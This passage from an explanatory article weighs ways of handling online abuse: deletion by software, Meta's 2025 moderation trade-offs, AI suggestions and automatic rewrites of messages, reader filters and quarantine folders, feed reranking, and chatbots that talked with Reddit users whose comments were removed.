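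The measure would also count the return of people driven away by abuse as a distortion. Suppose abuse has driven 50 women away from the council's page, and they come back after the council starts removing it. The page now represents the town better, but the new comments move the cloud further from where it started. Habibi and colleagues left out such reactions to isolate the direct effect of deletion. They suggest that others could use the measure to study how people respond. However, it would show only how much the discussion had changed, so someone would still have to judge whether it had improved.

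Twitter had also already moderated the tweets, and 13% of the sampled accounts were no longer active. The results therefore describe the effect of adding stricter filtering to Twitter's existing rules. A platform with no moderation might lose or gain more from its first filter.

### Meta's mistakes

The simulation treated Perspective's scores as the rule, so the filter could not misapply it. Real platforms have written rules and often misapply them. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, the head of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote that the company had removed millions of posts a day in the previous month. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

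Meta responded by raising the confidence threshold its software had to meet before removing a post. It stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and relied on users to report them. It also loosened its rules on hate speech, which PEN America says now allow more abuse of women, LGBTQ+ people and immigrants.

Meta's report on the first quarter of 2025 showed the expected trade-off. The company estimated that it made about 50% fewer mistaken removals in the United States than in the previous quarter. But on Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of the content people viewed, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

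A platform can make fewer mistaken removals just by removing fewer posts, without making better decisions. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it then removes only 500, 75 of them wrongly, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. It has also left up 425 harmful posts that it would previously have removed. To show that its software had improved, Meta would need to report both the share of removals that were wrong and the share of harmful posts that it missed.

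The average increase in bullying was small, at about one additional view in 10,000, or roughly 11 more such posts a year for someone who looks at 300 posts a day. But abuse isn't spread evenly, so the average can hide a severe increase for a few people. The figures for hate speech are even harder to compare over time, because posts that Meta has decided to allow no longer count as violations, even if they hurt many people.

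### Asking the writer first

A site can avoid some of these problems by offering the writer a milder version before the message goes out. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran an early trial of this in October 2022. They recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not for private online chats about the subject.

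In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The program interrupted the first message longer than four words, and then one message in every other turn, regardless of the messages' tone. It offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, with or without edits, or keep the original.

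Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners benefited more than they did:

- Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling respected and understood.
- Their willingness to respect political opponents and let them express their views rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 points after four or more suggestions.
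- The people who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation any higher, but they also became more willing to respect opponents.

Participants' opinions about guns changed no more than they did in ordinary chats, which is reassuring because a tool meant to make people more polite shouldn't also sway their views. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect on the participants. Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the intended length, so the results for four or more suggestions come from the more persistent pairs.

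The trial provides little evidence of how abusive people would respond. The participants had volunteered to talk to an opponent, and GPT-3 often suggested rewording messages that weren't rude. Someone who has just typed an insult may be much less willing to replace it. The suggestions also added things that the writer had not said. A person who sends "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may not believe it, though they did choose to send it.

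Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary how political messages to people in the United States and Britain were written. Messages that combined a respectful tone, reasons and a willingness to compromise were about 1.6 to 2 times as likely to get a high-quality reply. Readers also became more open to other views, but their own opinions did not change. These results are encouraging, but politeness was only one of the three features. Removing the insults from a message that gives no reasons would probably achieve less, and a program that adds the missing reasons is making the argument for the writer.

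*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four kinds of AI help in a simulated chat room, including feedback on draft comments and suggested replies. Participants given any kind of help except suggested replies rated the responses to their own comments significantly lower than participants without AI help did. Feedback on drafts may therefore make a discussion less satisfying even when it is meant to improve it.

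### Rewriting without asking

Asking writers to revise their own posts works only if they are willing. A platform could instead rewrite abusive posts automatically, as Habibi and colleagues did in their simulation. They warn that users may find this intrusive or manipulative. A deletion may be unfair, but only a rewrite can make the writer appear to say things they never wrote, like the additions in GPT-5's Arabic rewrites.

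Readers need to know about the change too. Otherwise, a local journalist might quote a polite version of the streetlight complaint as the resident's own words. Labelling the post as changed by software would prevent this, but it would also reveal that the original was abusive, and some readers would imagine something worse than "useless idiots".

The methods differ mainly in who controls the change and whether anyone can undo it:

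| Method | Who decides | What the public sees | Recovering the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion before posting | The writer | The version the writer chose | Only the writer can, from the draft |
| Automatic rewrite | The platform | The new version | Possible if the platform keeps it and provides a link |
| Deletion | The platform | Nothing | Usually impossible for readers |
| Reader's own filter | The reader, within the limits of the software | The original | The reader can switch the filter off |
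| Quarantine folder | The person who receives the post | The original, if it was public | The recipient can open the folder |

An automatic rewrite would be easier to defend if the platform told the writer at once and let them approve the new version, edit it or withdraw the post. The platform could also keep the original behind a link for readers. These measures would not be enough for a threat, because the person in danger needs to know about it and the police may need the exact words. The platform should hide such a post from the public and preserve it as evidence.

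A link to the original also lets people outside the platform check whether the software's rewrites reverse some people's opinions or standardise their dialect. They can't do this if the platform deletes the originals. The link does expose readers to the abuse, but only if they choose to click it.

### Filters and folders for readers

Readers who filter their own feeds don't need anyone else's consent. Most large platforms offer some form of this filtering. On X, people can mute words, accounts and single posts. Instagram hides comments with offensive words by default and lets users click to reveal them. TikTok has an optional mode that hides comments from strangers and comments similar to ones the user has disliked, reported or deleted.

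PEN America and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, which published the same report under the title *Digital Harassment*, object that these tools are scattered across menus and often give users little control. Lists of muted words take work to maintain. The ready-made filters can usually only be turned on or off, and users can't easily see everything they have hidden.

The two organisations propose treating abuse more like spam, an idea they credit to the journalist Sarah Jeong. Email providers don't destroy suspected junk. They move it to a folder, where the owner can check it or ignore it. A similar folder for abuse would work in three stages:

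1. Software checks incoming replies, comments and private messages, and moves any that look abusive into a quarantine folder.
2. The recipient opens the folder when it suits them, with the contents blurred until they choose to look. They can also ask a friend, an employer or a support group to read it for them.
3. They or their helper restore harmless messages, report or block abusive senders, or do nothing. The folder keeps a record either way.

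This would make a false positive much less harmful. If the filter wrongly quarantines the resident's complaint, the councillor can find it in the folder and restore it, and other people can still read it on the page. Each recipient can also choose their own filter settings. Some will want to see nothing unpleasant, while a journalist may need to search through ordinary insults for a credible death threat.

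Keeping filtered messages available helps only if people check them. In the earlier Nextdoor trial, people hardly ever used the switch that revealed filtered comments. Someone who is being threatened has a better reason to check than a neighbour reading about parking, but could still miss a dangerous message in a folder of 3,000. For this reason, PEN America and Consumer Reports suggest flagging especially dangerous messages.

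The two organisations don't want the folder to replace platforms' own moderation, which would leave all the work to the people under attack. They also recognise that abuse is harder to identify than spam, because people disagree about what counts as abuse.

Reordering posts is less drastic than hiding them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American presidential election. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, except in a control group. One method lowered toxic posts and raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.

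Together, the five methods reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The method that moved toxic posts down was one of two that had a statistically significant effect individually. But it also promoted constructive posts, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing toxicity.

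The side effects were small too. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat fewer positive experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being across the five methods, whereas the 2026 trial that removed toxic posts from people's feeds increased their symptoms of anxiety and depression. One possible reason for the difference is that three of the five methods left all the original posts in the feed, so people could still see a friend's angry post if they scrolled far enough. But the other two methods replaced political posts, and the trials differed in many other ways.

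The participants installed the extension themselves and agreed to take part in an experiment, but they did not choose how the extension changed their feeds or know which version they would get. A commercial filter should let users choose, and tell them what it moves or hides. People might also respond differently to a filter they had picked themselves, which neither trial tested.

### Talking to people who post abuse

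Filters and rewrites deal with abuse one message at a time, so the same person can keep writing more. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to change the writers instead. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. When moderators removed a comment that Perspective also scored as toxic, the researchers privately invited its writer to talk to a chatbot about their online behaviour.

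About 12% of the people invited agreed to take part, giving 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group that received no chatbot messages. The others talked to versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with different instructions, such as telling stories or explaining the community's rules.

The first chatbots asked people why they had written the comment that moderators removed. Many participants became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. For the second round, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them start with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

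| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Some of these conversations were surprisingly candid. One participant described being lonely and responding to rejection with stored-up anger. Another admitted that they enjoyed venting without consequences, and others asked for advice and promised to do better.

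But the researchers found no measurable change in behaviour over the following month. People who had talked to a chatbot did not write significantly fewer toxic comments than the control group, and moderators removed their comments about as often. The researchers also checked for suspensions in the second round, and found that Reddit suspended people who had talked to a chatbot about as often as the control group. The results were similar when the researchers pooled all the chatbot groups.

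The trial divided 893 people among seven groups, so it could have missed a small improvement. The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the models are now old. Still, the result is a reason not to judge such a program by what people say to it. Those who had been most toxic before the trial were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, and the people who reflected on their behaviour may have seldom posted abuse to begin with.

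Suggestions before posting could have the same weakness, because they only work if the writer accepts them. A site would still need another way to deal with people who refuse. The chatbots might do better if good behaviour were rewarded, and Foote and colleagues suggest lifting bans or suspensions for people who take part in good faith. That would give the most hostile users a reason to talk, but it would also encourage them to fake remorse, so moderators would need to watch what they posted afterwards.
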